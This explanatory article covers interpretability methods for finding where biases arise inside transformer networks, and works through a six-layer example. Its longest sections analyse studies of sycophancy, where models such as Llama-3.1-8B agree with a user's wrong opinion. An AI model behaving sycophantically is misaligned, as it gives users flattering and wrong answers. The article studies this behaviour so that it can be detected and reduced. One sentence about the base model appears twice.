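# Where a bias becomes decodable and where it is computed in a layered network

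## What it means to say that a bias is at a layer

Language models and image classifiers often favour one answer for reasons unrelated to the question. A model may answer "No" more often than that is correct, or give the answer that matches an opinion the user mentioned. Such a preference counts as a *bias* if it remains on questions whose correct answers are divided evenly among the options, or if an irrelevant cue in the prompt produces it.

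Each layer in these networks works on the results of the layers before it, so a researcher who has measured a bias can ask which layer it comes from. Researchers usually try to read the preferred answer out of each intermediate layer in turn. This identifies the first layer where the answer shows, which can differ from the layer the bias comes from, although researchers often call it the source. A six-layer network simple enough to work out by hand can show the difference.

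### A lean towards "No"

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 language models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families, all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and inspect them. About 6,600 of the questions were yes-or-no questions, ranging from simple sums ("Is 2 plus 4 equal to 6?") to short reading-comprehension puzzles. When the prompt began with an instruction and two solved examples, all 12 models leaned moderately towards "No".

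A count of "No" answers would not have shown this by itself. If "No" is the right answer to 70 questions out of 100, a perfect model says "No" 70 times. Bhatt and Ivanova therefore used sets in which each answer was correct equally often, and measured how far the model's answers strayed from the even split. Their measure is the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |G(x) − M(x)|,

where G(x) is the share of questions whose correct answer is x and M(x) is the share of questions to which the model answers x. With only two answers the formula boils down to the distance between the model's share of "No" and one half. A model that says "No" to 70% of a balanced set has a TVD of 0.2.

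The base version of Llama3.1-8B had a bias of 0.41 on the reading-comprehension puzzles, meaning that it gave the same word as its answer 91% of the time. Its accuracy was 59.0%, which is the highest possible on a balanced set with that split of answers. The favoured word is correct for 50% of the questions, and the other word can add at most 9 points. To within rounding, the model was right every time it used the less favoured word, but it used that word far too rarely. Bhatt and Ivanova corrected for this by averaging each answer's log-probability (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it) over a small balanced sample, then subtracting that average from the answer's score on each remaining question. Accuracy rose by 28.9 points, so the network had distinguished true statements from false ones quite well, but a bias in the final scores had hidden this.

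An average over all questions can hide such a tilt, because near-perfect accuracy on one kind of question offsets near-total failure on the other. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore uses the lower of the two accuracies. Some models in that study leaned strongly to "Yes" and others strongly to "No", so the uniform "No" in Bhatt and Ivanova's sample may be partly due to their choice of models and prompts.

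Balancing the correct answers does not show what exactly the model prefers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a "No" is at once a verdict on the proposition, a particular word, and a position in the printed list of options. It flipped each of these separately, in 1.35 million trials on ten frontier models, and found that the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from surface form. The wording of the question also has a large effect. When *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) turned neutral A-or-B questions in English into yes-or-no questions, the answers equivalent to "No" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

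When Bhatt and Ivanova applied the correction for one prompt format to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one case in ten. Applying it to another model went no better, and applying it to another dataset succeeded about one time in five. If the network simply added a fixed bonus to "No" at the end, the correction should have carried over between prompts. The 80% threshold is strict, and part of the bias may be fixed, but most of it seems to depend on the input, which means that the network computes it somewhere before the end. Bhatt and Ivanova leave tracing its origin to future work.

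### What a layer does

A *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, cuts its prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At the position of each token the network keeps a running vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, and this is the *residual stream*. Every layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the stream after layer l as

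h_l = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over the layers k = 1 to l,

where h_0 is the vector that stands for the token at the start. Since the stream is a sum, whatever layer 1 writes stays in it until some later layer writes the opposite.

Each layer has two parts, attention (Attn) and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The MLP works at one position at a time, passing the vector there through a nonlinear function and adding the result to the stream. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which are the only components that move information between positions. The model predicts its answer from the stream at the *last position*, the final token of the prompt, so an earlier cue can affect the answer only if some head carries information about it to that position.

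A head does two largely independent things, as McCormick (2025) explains. *Queries* and *keys* determine where the head attends. The position that receives information produces a query vector, the positions it can draw on produce keys, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. *Values*, together with the head's output weights, determine what the head copies from those positions into the stream. A preference can therefore arise from where a head attends, even if the head copies the same sort of content on every prompt.

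Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it a yes-or-no question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour word back to "banana" when the colour fitted the fruit, and another group did so when it did not. They then altered only the queries of these heads, weakening a component that represented "yellow" and strengthening one that represented "red". Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". Flipping a "No" into a "Yes" took larger changes. That looks a little like a built-in bias towards "No", although Kamath and colleagues suggest another reading, in which the model accepts a statement as true only if several checks all succeed, so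 one failed check is enough to reject it.

### Reading a layer and changing it

After its last layer a transformer normalises the vector at the last position, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by an output matrix W_U. The product holds one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores then turn into probabilities. The *logit lens* applies the same two operations to an earlier layer:

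logits at layer l = W_U · Norm(h_l).

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show that applying it at layer l amounts to running the rest of the network with the output of every remaining layer set to zero. The lens therefore shows what the model would answer if the layers after l added nothing. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may change that answer, so a token ranked highest at layer 10 may not rank highest at the final layer, and that information the model depends on may never rank highly at all.

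The lens detects only what is *output-ready*, meaning written along the directions that the output matrix turns into answer scores. A network doesn't have to write that way from the start. Nostalgebraist imagined a network that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. The lens would return nonsense, even though all the information would still be there. GPT-2 itself shows a milder form of this effect. Given a text that begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and then repeats the phrase "when people say", the model correctly predicts a second "plasma", but the lens ranks that word first at the last position only in the final few layers. The first "plasma" was in the prompt the whole time, and the stream at its own position preserved it unusually well.

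A different problem is that, at early layers, the lens can show a lean that the model does not have. Belrose and colleagues compared the lens's average predictions with the model's own in GPT-Neo-2.7B and found a gap of 4 or 5 bits at most layers. The gap between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits. The lens itself is therefore skewed towards some tokens, though other lenses, which researchers fit to each layer, reduce this. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that frequent words also tend to rank highest at early layers, whatever the context. So if "No" ranks above "Yes" under the lens at layer 2, these effects alone may be the reason.

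Comparing two prompts at the same layer is safer than trusting a single reading. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) does this with its "first divergence layer", the earliest layer at which the lens's top token differs between a question and a reworded version of it. This is one way to define an *onset layer*, the first layer at which a chosen readout shows the preferred answer ahead by a chosen margin. The onset layer may change if the readout or the margin changes.

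A *probe* is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, that a researcher trains to predict some property from one layer's activations (the numbers that the layer produces on a given prompt). The property might be whether the prompt contained the cue. A probe is less tied to the output than the lens because it can pick up information along any direction, output-ready or not. Calling a property *decodable* at a layer means only that a stated readout, whether a probe or the lens, can recover it there. Barez and colleagues stress that a probe's success shows little, because the probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the property, and even if it detected the property itself, later layers may never use that information. They recommend comparing the probe with one trained on random labels, and testing by intervention whether the information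 matters.

*Activation patching* is an intervention of that kind. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one activation with the corresponding saved one and letting the rest of the computation proceed. If the score of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. It need not have carried any other information, because the prompts differ only in the landmark. For a bias, the natural pair is a prompt with the cue and the same prompt without it, and the natural measure is the *logit difference*, the score of one answer minus the score of the other.

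Patching can run in either direction. Putting an activation from the unbiased run into the biased run tests whether the bias depends on the activation it replaces. Putting the biased run's activation into the unbiased run tests whether that activation is enough to produce the bias. The results can differ, for instance when either of two components is enough on its own.

*Ablation*, which needs no second prompt, sets a component's output to zero or replaces it with its average over many prompts. Whatever then changes in the answer depended on that component. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the average to zero because zero has no special meaning inside a network, and they prefer patching to either because ablation disturbs everything the component does. Other components also sometimes compensate for the ablated one, which makes it look less important than it is. In one case Heimersheim and Nanda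 cite, backup components made up for about 70% of the loss.

With interventions, we can test a stricter property than decodability. A component *computes* the bias, or a stage of it, if it produces the relevant quantity from its inputs and changing that computation changes the final preference.

### Six layers worked through

Take a transformer with six layers that has to answer A or B. The prompt contains an irrelevant cue, and without the cue the two answers tie. Leave normalisation aside. The bias then arises in three steps:

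1. In layer 1, the MLP at the cue token writes 3 units along a direction v, which the output matrix ignores (W_U · v = 0).
2. In layer 3, a head at the last position attends to the cue token and copies the 3 units of v into the stream there.
3. In layer 5, the MLP at the last position takes the amount of v that it finds, multiplies it by 0.8 and writes the result along the A-minus-B direction, where each unit adds 1 to the logit difference.

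Layers 2, 4 and 6 have no relevant effect here. The final logit difference is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which gives odds of e^2.4, or about 11 to 1. If A and B are the only candidates, A gets about 92% of the probability.

Directions like v are common. The version of GPT-2 with 1,558 million parameters has 1,600 dimensions in its stream, and only one direction separates the score of A from the score of B. A layer can write along any of the remaining 1,599 without changing the difference between the two scores.

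The table traces the stream through the network. The two columns on the right give the final logit difference in the biased run when its whole stream at one position, after the given layer, is replaced with the stream from the unbiased run.

| After layer | v at the cue token | v at the last position | Lens at the last position, A minus B | Final A minus B, last position patched | Final A minus B, cue token patched |
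|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

After layer 3, the last position holds 3 units of v, but the output matrix maps v to zero, so the lens still shows A and B tied. They are also tied after layer 4. The lens first shows a difference after layer 5, and it is the full 2.4. Normalisation would rescale these numbers but would not change the layer where the difference first appears.

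Patching the last position places the bias at an earlier layer. A patch after layer 1 or 2 has no effect because the last position has not yet received anything from the cue, so the patch replaces zero with zero. The head in layer 3 then copies v as usual, and the full bias remains. A patch after layer 3 removes the copied v, so the MLP in layer 5 has no v to act on and the answers tie.

The pattern reverses at the cue token. A patch there after layer 1 or 2 eliminates the bias, because it removes v before the head copies it. The same patch after layer 3 leaves the bias in place, because the head has already copied v.

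Which layer the bias is at depends on what "at" means. The network first computes the quantity on which the preference depends in layer 1, at a token other than the last. The last position has everything it needs to produce the preference at layer 3, and the preference becomes output-ready at layer 5. A researcher who had only the lens would report layer 5 and, by the usual inference, call it the source.

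*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes direct logit attribution, a relative of the lens that finds the components that write an answer into the stream. It multiplies the output matrix by what a single layer adds instead of by the whole stream. Here it would attribute all 2.4 to layer 5 and nothing to layers 1 and 3, although the bias vanishes without them. In zero ablation, setting any one of the layer 1 MLP, the layer 3 head or the layer 5 MLP to zero removes the bias completely. Average ablation is harder to interpret. If half of the prompts contain the cue, the layer 1 MLP writes 1.5 units of v on average, and replacing its output with that average leaves a logit difference of 1.2, or about 77% for A, on every prompt, including those that had no bias before.

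A probe at the last position would detect the cue from layer 3 on, two layers before the lens would. A probe at the cue token would succeed at every layer, because the 3 units of v remain there up to layer 6. Nothing in the network uses those units after layer 3, even though they are still perfectly decodable.

Real networks show the same relay, though the boundaries between layers are less sharp. *MicroLens* (2026) reports a "handoff" in which attention moves information to the last token at particular layers. *For What Reason?* (2026) studied a LLaMA model that had to choose between "able" and "unable" after a sentence containing "so" or "yet". Patching attention at the "so" or "yet" had an effect in the early to middle layers. Patching the stream at the final token did little in the lower layers and flipped the choice at around layer 15. The cue there is legitimate, since the right answer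 depends on it, but the order of events matches the table.

Now suppose that layers 1 and 3 contribute nothing, and that the MLP in layer 5 adds 2.4 along the A-minus-B direction on every prompt, with or without the cue, from a constant stored in its weights. The lens readings are the same as before: zero through layer 4 and 2.4 from layer 5 on. In this network, however, the bias does begin at layer 5. Zeroing the layer 1 MLP distinguishes the two networks, because it removes the cue-driven bias and leaves the constant one unchanged. Patching from a prompt without the cue doesn't affect the constant bias, because that run leans just as far towards A. Average ablation of layer 5 doesn't remove it either, because the average output includes the same 2.4. Setting the layer 5 output to zero does remove it. Any part of a general lean towards "No" that works this way has no cue to remove, so researchers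 have no unbiased run to patch from.

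## Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion: present early, visible late

People often mention what they think the answer is when they ask a language model a question, and models tend to agree with them even when they are wrong. This bias, called *sycophancy*, is convenient to trace through a network because the cue is one short sentence that a researcher can add, remove or reword. Two research groups looked for its origin in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One relied on the logit lens and placed the origin in the late layers. The other patched layer by layer and found the opinion already affecting the answer at about layer 12 of 32, where the lens shows nothing.

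### Reading the preference with the lens

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models four-option exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Before each question they put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a randomly chosen wrong option. On average the models gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference (4.4% at most for any model). Attributing the belief to someone else ("they believe") lowered agreement by 13.6% on average.

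To find the layer responsible, Li and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The lens gives four logits per layer, one for each option, and from these they computed a *decision score* for each option x:

DS(x) = (l_x − min) / (max − min + ε),

where l_x is the option's logit, min and max are the lowest and highest of the four, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The leading option scores 1, the last scores 0, and the other two fall in between. The size of the lead drops out. Logits of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 produce the same decision scores as logits of 12, 7, 7 and 2, so there is a leader at every layer on every question, even when its lead means nothing. Over many questions, meaningless leads should roughly cancel out.

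In Llama, the scores of the correct answer and the user's answer stayed close through layers 1 to 10, whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. They separated at around layers 16 to 19. The correct answer scored higher when the prompt contained no opinion, but when it contained one, the user's answer scored higher and became dominant at about layer 19. The corresponding shift in Qwen came at layer 22.

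Li and colleagues also compared the two prompts using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

P is the lens's next-token distribution for the plain prompt, and Q is its next-token distribution for the prompt with the opinion. The divergence between them, which is zero when they are identical, was negligible through the early and middle layers of Llama, then rose sharply and peaked at around layer 23. Li and colleagues concluded that sycophancy emerges in two stages, a late shift in the preferred answer and then a deeper change in the model's representations.

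Both measures depend on the lens, so we would expect a flat curve up to layer 15 both if the opinion had not reached the last position and if it had arrived there in a form not yet ready for output.

Activation patching could have distinguished these two cases, but Li and colleagues patched only one layer in each model. They chose the layer where the KL divergence peaks, which they gave as layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen. Layer 32 is Llama's last layer, but earlier in the paper they reported a peak near layer 23. In their comparison of first-person and third-person opinions, the divergence is highest in the final layer, so layer 23 may only be a local peak. The conference version, listed as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), keeps both numbers.

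When Li and colleagues replaced Llama's activation in the opinion run with the one from the plain run, agreement fell by 36%. The reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. They took this as confirmation that late-layer representations cause sycophancy, but such results were close to guaranteed. A run that receives another run's final state at the last position will also give that run's answer, because no layers remain to change it. The 47% is about what one would expect, since Llama agreed with between 46% and 49% of the wrong opinions when the user claimed some level of expertise.

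This design could not have detected an earlier cause. In the six-layer network, a patch at the last position after layer 6 removes the bias even though the bias begins in layer 1. A successful patch only shows that the signal has arrived by that layer. To find out when it arrived, a researcher has to move the patch to earlier layers until it stops working.

### Swapping the labels

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) did move the patch in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They started from 2,476 MMLU questions in the natural sciences, medicine and engineering, leaving out mathematics because it requires multi-step computation. They kept only the questions that Llama answered correctly on its own and still answered correctly when options swapped letters or texts. These checks exclude most cases in which a model agrees with a user because it doesn't know the answer.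 Even so, on 32.8% of the remaining questions, Llama switched to at least one of the three wrong options when the user stated it. The researchers ran their experiments on these questions.

Each question came in three versions. In one example, the correct answer is (D), helium. The *plain* prompt contains only the question and its options, and the model answers D. The *deceptive* prompt adds that the user believes the answer is (B), hydrogen, and the model answers B. The *label-swapped* prompt contains no opinion but swaps the letters of these two options, so helium becomes (B). The model answers B, which is now correct. All three prompts end with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the answer.

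The label-swapped prompt controls for layers that matter simply because they hold the chosen letter. Any patching experiment on the deceptive prompt will find such layers, whatever the model's reason for choosing that letter. In the label-swapped run, the letter also changes from D to B, but no opinion is involved. So a layer where patching restores D in both runs probably holds the answer the model has retrieved. If patching restores D only in the deceptive run, the layer holds something that comes from the opinion, before the model has retrieved an answer.

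Chen and colleagues use *answer retrieval* for the step that writes an output-ready candidate answer into the stream at the last position, and *opinion registration* for the step that writes the user's opinion there in a form that is not output-ready.

They measured the effect of each patch with a normalised logit difference. Let Δ be the logit difference between the letter that the model gives in the plain run and the one it gives in the altered run. After a patch at layer l,

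normalised difference = (Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_plain − Δ_altered).

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's preference. Suppose Δ is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the deceptive run, and a patch raises the deceptive run's Δ to 1. The normalised difference is then (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. Because Δ is now above zero, the model prefers the correct answer again. A patch can therefore flip the answer well before the normalised difference reaches 1.

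The lens gave much the same picture as in Li and colleagues' study. Among the four answer tokens, every option stayed near the chance level of 25% through layer 16. After that, the correct answer rose sharply in the plain run and the user's answer rose sharply in the deceptive run. (Chen and colleagues count Llama's layers from 0 to 31, so their numbers may be one lower than Li and colleagues' for the same layer.)

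Patching from the plain run into the label-swapped run matched the lens results. The normalised difference stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, so the last position received no usable information about the correct letter before then. But when Chen and colleagues patched the same plain activations into the deceptive run, the answer began to recover at around layer 12. Something that pushes the model towards the user's answer had therefore reached the last position about five layers before any answer did.

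Chen and colleagues place the boundary at layer 16, the last layer at which the median normalised difference in the label-swapped run is below 0.1. Any threshold between 0.050 and 0.131 gives the same layer. The start at layer 12 is less exact because they set no comparable threshold for it and chose it as the point where a curve begins to rise.

One would also expect a gradual rise from this kind of patch, because a patch at layer 12 removes only what has arrived by that layer. Attention heads in layers 13 to 16 can still copy the opinion from the user's sentence.

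The comparison is weakened because the deceptive prompt contains a sentence that the plain prompt lacks. Substituting the plain activation removes everything that sentence changed, which might include a general signal that the user has an opinion, as well as the opinion itself. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues had to look at the components that write to the activation.

### The heads that carry the opinion

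Chen and colleagues separately patched the output of each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads at the last position. In the label-swapped run, the heads with large effects were concentrated at layer 17 and later. In the deceptive run, late heads also mattered, but so did some heads several layers before the boundary.

They then compared each head's effect in the two runs. For heads after layer 16 the correlation was r = 0.85, so late heads tend to matter about as much when the user states an opinion as when the labels are swapped. Chen and colleagues call these *answer retrieval heads*, because they appear to fetch answers in general, regardless of why the model chose them. For heads up to layer 16 the correlation was only 0.26. This is not strong evidence by itself, because early heads have almost no effect in the label-swapped run, which leaves little for their effects in the deceptive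 run to correlate with. Stronger evidence comes from the early heads that have large effects in one run and almost none in the other, which Chen and colleagues call *opinion heads*.

A few opinion heads account for most of the bias. Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model agreed with the user in the deceptive run, so agreement started at 100%. When they replaced the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads with those from the plain run, agreement fell to 13.5%. All four heads lie at or before layer 16, where the lens still shows the options near chance.

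Chen and colleagues trained probes on the vectors that the heads write at the last position. In the deceptive run, probes could recover the user's wrong answer from the opinion heads but could not recover the correct answer well. In the plain run, they recovered neither answer well. The opinion heads therefore encode which option the user favours, because a general signal that the user holds some opinion would not let a probe tell B from C. Probes on the answer retrieval heads recovered the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the deceptive run, so these heads carry whichever answer the model is about to give.

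The label-swap control provides evidence that the opinion heads hold the user's opinion rather than the upcoming answer. The probes alone could not show this, since the opinion and the answer are the same on every question in the deceptive run. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Gotta Catch them all (2026)*, for instance, reports that at one layer, probes identify the type of sycophancy perfectly, but removing that information hardly changes the output.

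Ablation tests whether the model needs the heads. Zeroing the output of a single opinion head raised accuracy on the deceptive prompts from zero to as much as 44%, and lowered accuracy on the plain prompts by at most 6 percentage points. Ablating a small set of the heads together eliminated most of the sycophancy with little loss of plain accuracy. The loss could be larger on other questions, because those in this test had all passed several checks that the model could answer them reliably. Still, plain accuracy would have collapsed along with the sycophancy if the model had relied on the opinion heads to answer.

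### Whether the heads just copy a letter

A simpler explanation is that these heads are *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy whatever came next. Many language models contain them. The user says "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model's reply begins with "I believe the answer is (". An induction head would produce a B without representing anybody's opinion.

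Chen and colleagues tested for this by giving the model a repeated sequence of random tokens. They measured how strongly each head attends to the token that followed the current one last time, and how strongly it promotes that token. Seven heads in Llama scored in the top 5% on both measures, and none of them was among the ten strongest opinion heads.

Chen and colleagues repeated the head patching on TriviaQA to give the model less to copy from the prompt. These trivia questions have no options or letters, and the user's wrong answer was a plausible alternative that the model itself had generated. They measured the preference at the first token of the answer. Eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as on MMLU, and the effects of all the early heads correlated at r = 0.85 between the two datasets. Two random picks of ten from the 544 heads in layers 0 to 16 would share about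 0.2 heads on average.

In TriviaQA, the user's sentence still contains the wrong answer, but in another version of the MMLU test the user only described it. Instead of naming hydrogen, the user said that the answer was the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars. The description shared no content words with the option. Eight of the ten strongest heads were again among the original ten (r = 0.86). Copying tokens would not easily produce this result, so earlier components have presumably worked out which option the description fits, or at least enough about it for these heads to pass on.

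These heads may pass on more than a user's opinion, though. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating? (2026)* added claims to factual questions and found that models frequently moved towards the claimed answer whether or not the prompt presented it as the user's belief. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, the models agreed with the source more often than with the user. Chen and colleagues' test of the base model, the version without instruction training, also suggests this. The prompt asserted "The answer is (B)" without mentioning a user, and most of the same heads carried the claim. The base model needed wording without "I" because it has had no training on conversations and so has no settled convention about whom "I" refers to.

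The base model needed this wording without "I" because it was not trained on conversations and so has no settled convention about whom "I" refers to.

### How an early signal can change what late heads fetch

An answer retrieval head at the last position forms its query from the stream there, which already contains the user's opinion by layer 17. Suppose a late head's query matches the four options with scores of 4 for D, 2 for B, and 0 for A and C. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so D gets 85% of it and the head mostly copies D. If an early head writes something into the stream that raises B's score by 3, B gets 72% of the attention and D gets 27%, so the late head mostly copies B, even though its weights are unchanged. The early signal only affects where the late head attends, so the lens detects nothing until that head copies the answer.

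Chen and colleagues propose such a redirection, and one of their experiments supports part of it. They tested whether an opinion head carries the answer itself or only a reference to it, such as "the option the user named", which later layers have to look up. They moved a head's output from one TriviaQA question into the run for an unrelated one. An answer should survive the move, but a reference should lose most of its meaning because the new prompt doesn't contain what it refers to. Moving an answer retrieval head's output substantially raised the probability of the original question's wrong answer, and moving an opinion head's output had about one-fifth of that effect. Opinion heads therefore seem to carry mostly a reference, though they may also carry some of the answer.

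The redirection remains an inference. Chen and colleagues show that the early heads affect the answer and that the late heads carry a different answer when the user states an opinion. They do not isolate the link between the two, for example by holding the late heads' attention fixed while changing the early heads' output. A late head might also take the answer from the user's sentence instead of the list of options. On TriviaQA, which has no list, the wrong answer appears only in the user's sentence.

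More direct evidence comes from a related case. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option factual questions with a short passage arguing for a wrong answer. They compared these prompts with versions that had a neutral sentence instead of the passage. In a Llama-3 model, one head in layer 17 had the strongest effect. Patching its whole output from the neutral run raised the probability of the correct option by 47.28 percentage points on average. Patching only its attention pattern, while leaving the content at each position unchanged, raised it by 42.10 points. Nearly nine-tenths of the head's effect therefore came from where it attended.

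Sun and colleagues also ran the kind of test that is missing for opinions. Changing the output of earlier layers normally changed the model's answer, but the answer changed much less when they held the attention of the important heads at its previous values.

In their case, however, the passage acted on the keys. Earlier heads read its keywords and altered the representations of the option tokens, so that the wrong option attracted more attention. Patching the last position in the early layers would miss this, because the altered information is at other positions until the layer 17 head reads it. Which route is available depends partly on the order of the prompt, because a token in these models can only receive information from tokens before it. Sun and colleagues put their passage before the options, as Li and colleagues did with the user's opinion, so it could affect the option tokens'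 representations. In Chen and colleagues' two-turn conversations, the user objects after the options have appeared, so the objection cannot change those representations.

For the same reason, the user's opinion is present in Llama before layer 12, which is roughly where it starts to affect the last position, as layer 3 was in the six-layer network. The user's sentence contains the favoured letter from the start, and the layers before 12 may already have processed that letter at its own position.

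### Other models and other kinds of pressure

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiments on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it. In both models, the opinion again takes effect before answer retrieval, but the signal is spread over more heads.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer before answer retrieval | 16 | 17 | 27 |
| Agreement left after patching the strongest opinion heads | 13.5% (4 heads) | 18.6% (10 heads) | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) |
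| Largest gain in deceptive accuracy from ablating one head | 44 points | 16.0 points | 17.8 points |
| Largest loss in plain accuracy from ablating one head | 6 points | 4.9 points | 5.3 points |

The small set of heads is thus partly specific to Llama, and removing sycophancy by ablation would be harder in the other two models. All three are small by current standards, and a much larger model may work differently.

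The mechanism also depends on what the user says. When the user rejected the model's first answer and proposed a different one, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as in the single-turn test. When the user only said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", without favouring another option, the overlap fell to four out of ten and the correlation across early heads fell to 0.27. Probes on several of the heads specific to this kind of pushback could recover the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress that answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports a compatible result in Gemma-3, where the heads most closely linked to giving in attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, which contains the user's disagreement. Chen and colleagues could not study this form of pressure in Gemma-2-9B because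 they had only 12 usable questions.

Not every study finds such a clear early stage. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) distinguished heads that read a cued answer from heads that write the answer. The researchers patched both groups at the answer position in conversations where the model took back its first answer. In Gemma-2-2b, this restored the original answer in 75% of cases, and both groups contributed. In Llama, it restored 44%, short of the 50% threshold for success set in advance, and patching the reading heads alone restored none. The researchers tested only three reading heads in Llama, so they could have missed a signal carried by others, but the result is a reason for caution about how completely anyone has mapped the early stage.

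### What the late layers do

Much of what Li and colleagues reported holds up. Chen and colleagues reproduced the lens result, and their patching of the label-swapped prompt confirmed by a different method that Llama settles on a letter at around layer 17. The late heads do write the wrong answer, and patching them in the deceptive run moves the model back towards the right one. Those layers are the place to look for the model's final choice just before it responds.

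Li and colleagues also noticed that, when the prompt includes an opinion, the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer. This fits an early signal that steers retrieval better than it fits their description of the opinion as overriding what the model has learned, since there is no correct answer to override in what the lens shows at the last position.

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) go further in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, describing a critical late layer at which the model erases its representation of the correct answer. They used medical questions with wrong hints attributed to people of varying expertise and, unlike Li and colleagues, found that models deferred more to higher authority. They used probes as well as the lens, so they may have detected information about the correct answer that the lens misses. Even so, finding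 the layer where that information disappears would not locate the signal that removes it.

Different interventions can also point to different components without contradicting each other. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* traces sycophancy to a single MLP weight matrix in ten of eleven models, while Chen and colleagues point to attention heads. If several components form a chain, as in the six-layer network, disabling any one of them can remove the bias.

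A comparison of Llama before and after instruction training suggests that the training makes the model more sycophantic by strengthening its opinion heads. These earlier heads pass information about which answer the user wants to the answer retrieval heads, which write the answer. Chen and colleagues found both groups already present in the base model. After training, the average effect of the ten strongest opinion heads had more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116 on the normalised scale, while that of the ten strongest answer retrieval heads had barely changed, from 0.117 to 0.118.

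## Choosing an answer letter: selected before it can be read

The late heads in Llama write whichever letter the model is about to give, whether or not the prompt contains a user's opinion. The gap between the patching and lens results might therefore appear on any multiple-choice question. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, applied both methods to questions with no misleading cue. In one 32-layer model, patching showed that layer 24 decides the answer, while the lens showed the largest gains for that answer at layers 26 and 29.

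### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to identify the right option and then produce its letter. Researchers call matching an option to its letter *symbol binding*, and a model can fail at it even when it has identified the right option. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested several sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, which is about chance, and scored 32% when tested on the text of the options instead. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% on letters and 65% on text.

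Wiegreffe and colleagues built a task, Colors, that requires almost nothing except symbol binding. A typical question reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and offers yellow, grey, blue and pink under the letters A to D. All the models they tested named the colour correctly every time when given no options, so a wrong letter means the model failed to handle the format. They also used MMLU and HellaSwag. In HellaSwag, the model picks the best continuation of a sentence.

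The researchers ran every question four times, with the correct option in each position, so a model that always answers "A" would score 25%. They repeated this with the labels 1/2/3/4 and Q/Z/R/X. For the internal experiments, they chose the best model from each of three families: Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

### Moving the correct option

The patching experiment uses two versions of the same question. Yellow is option A in one and option B in the other, and the model answers both correctly. For each layer in turn, Wiegreffe and colleagues patched the stream at the last position from the B version into the A version and checked which letter the model gave.

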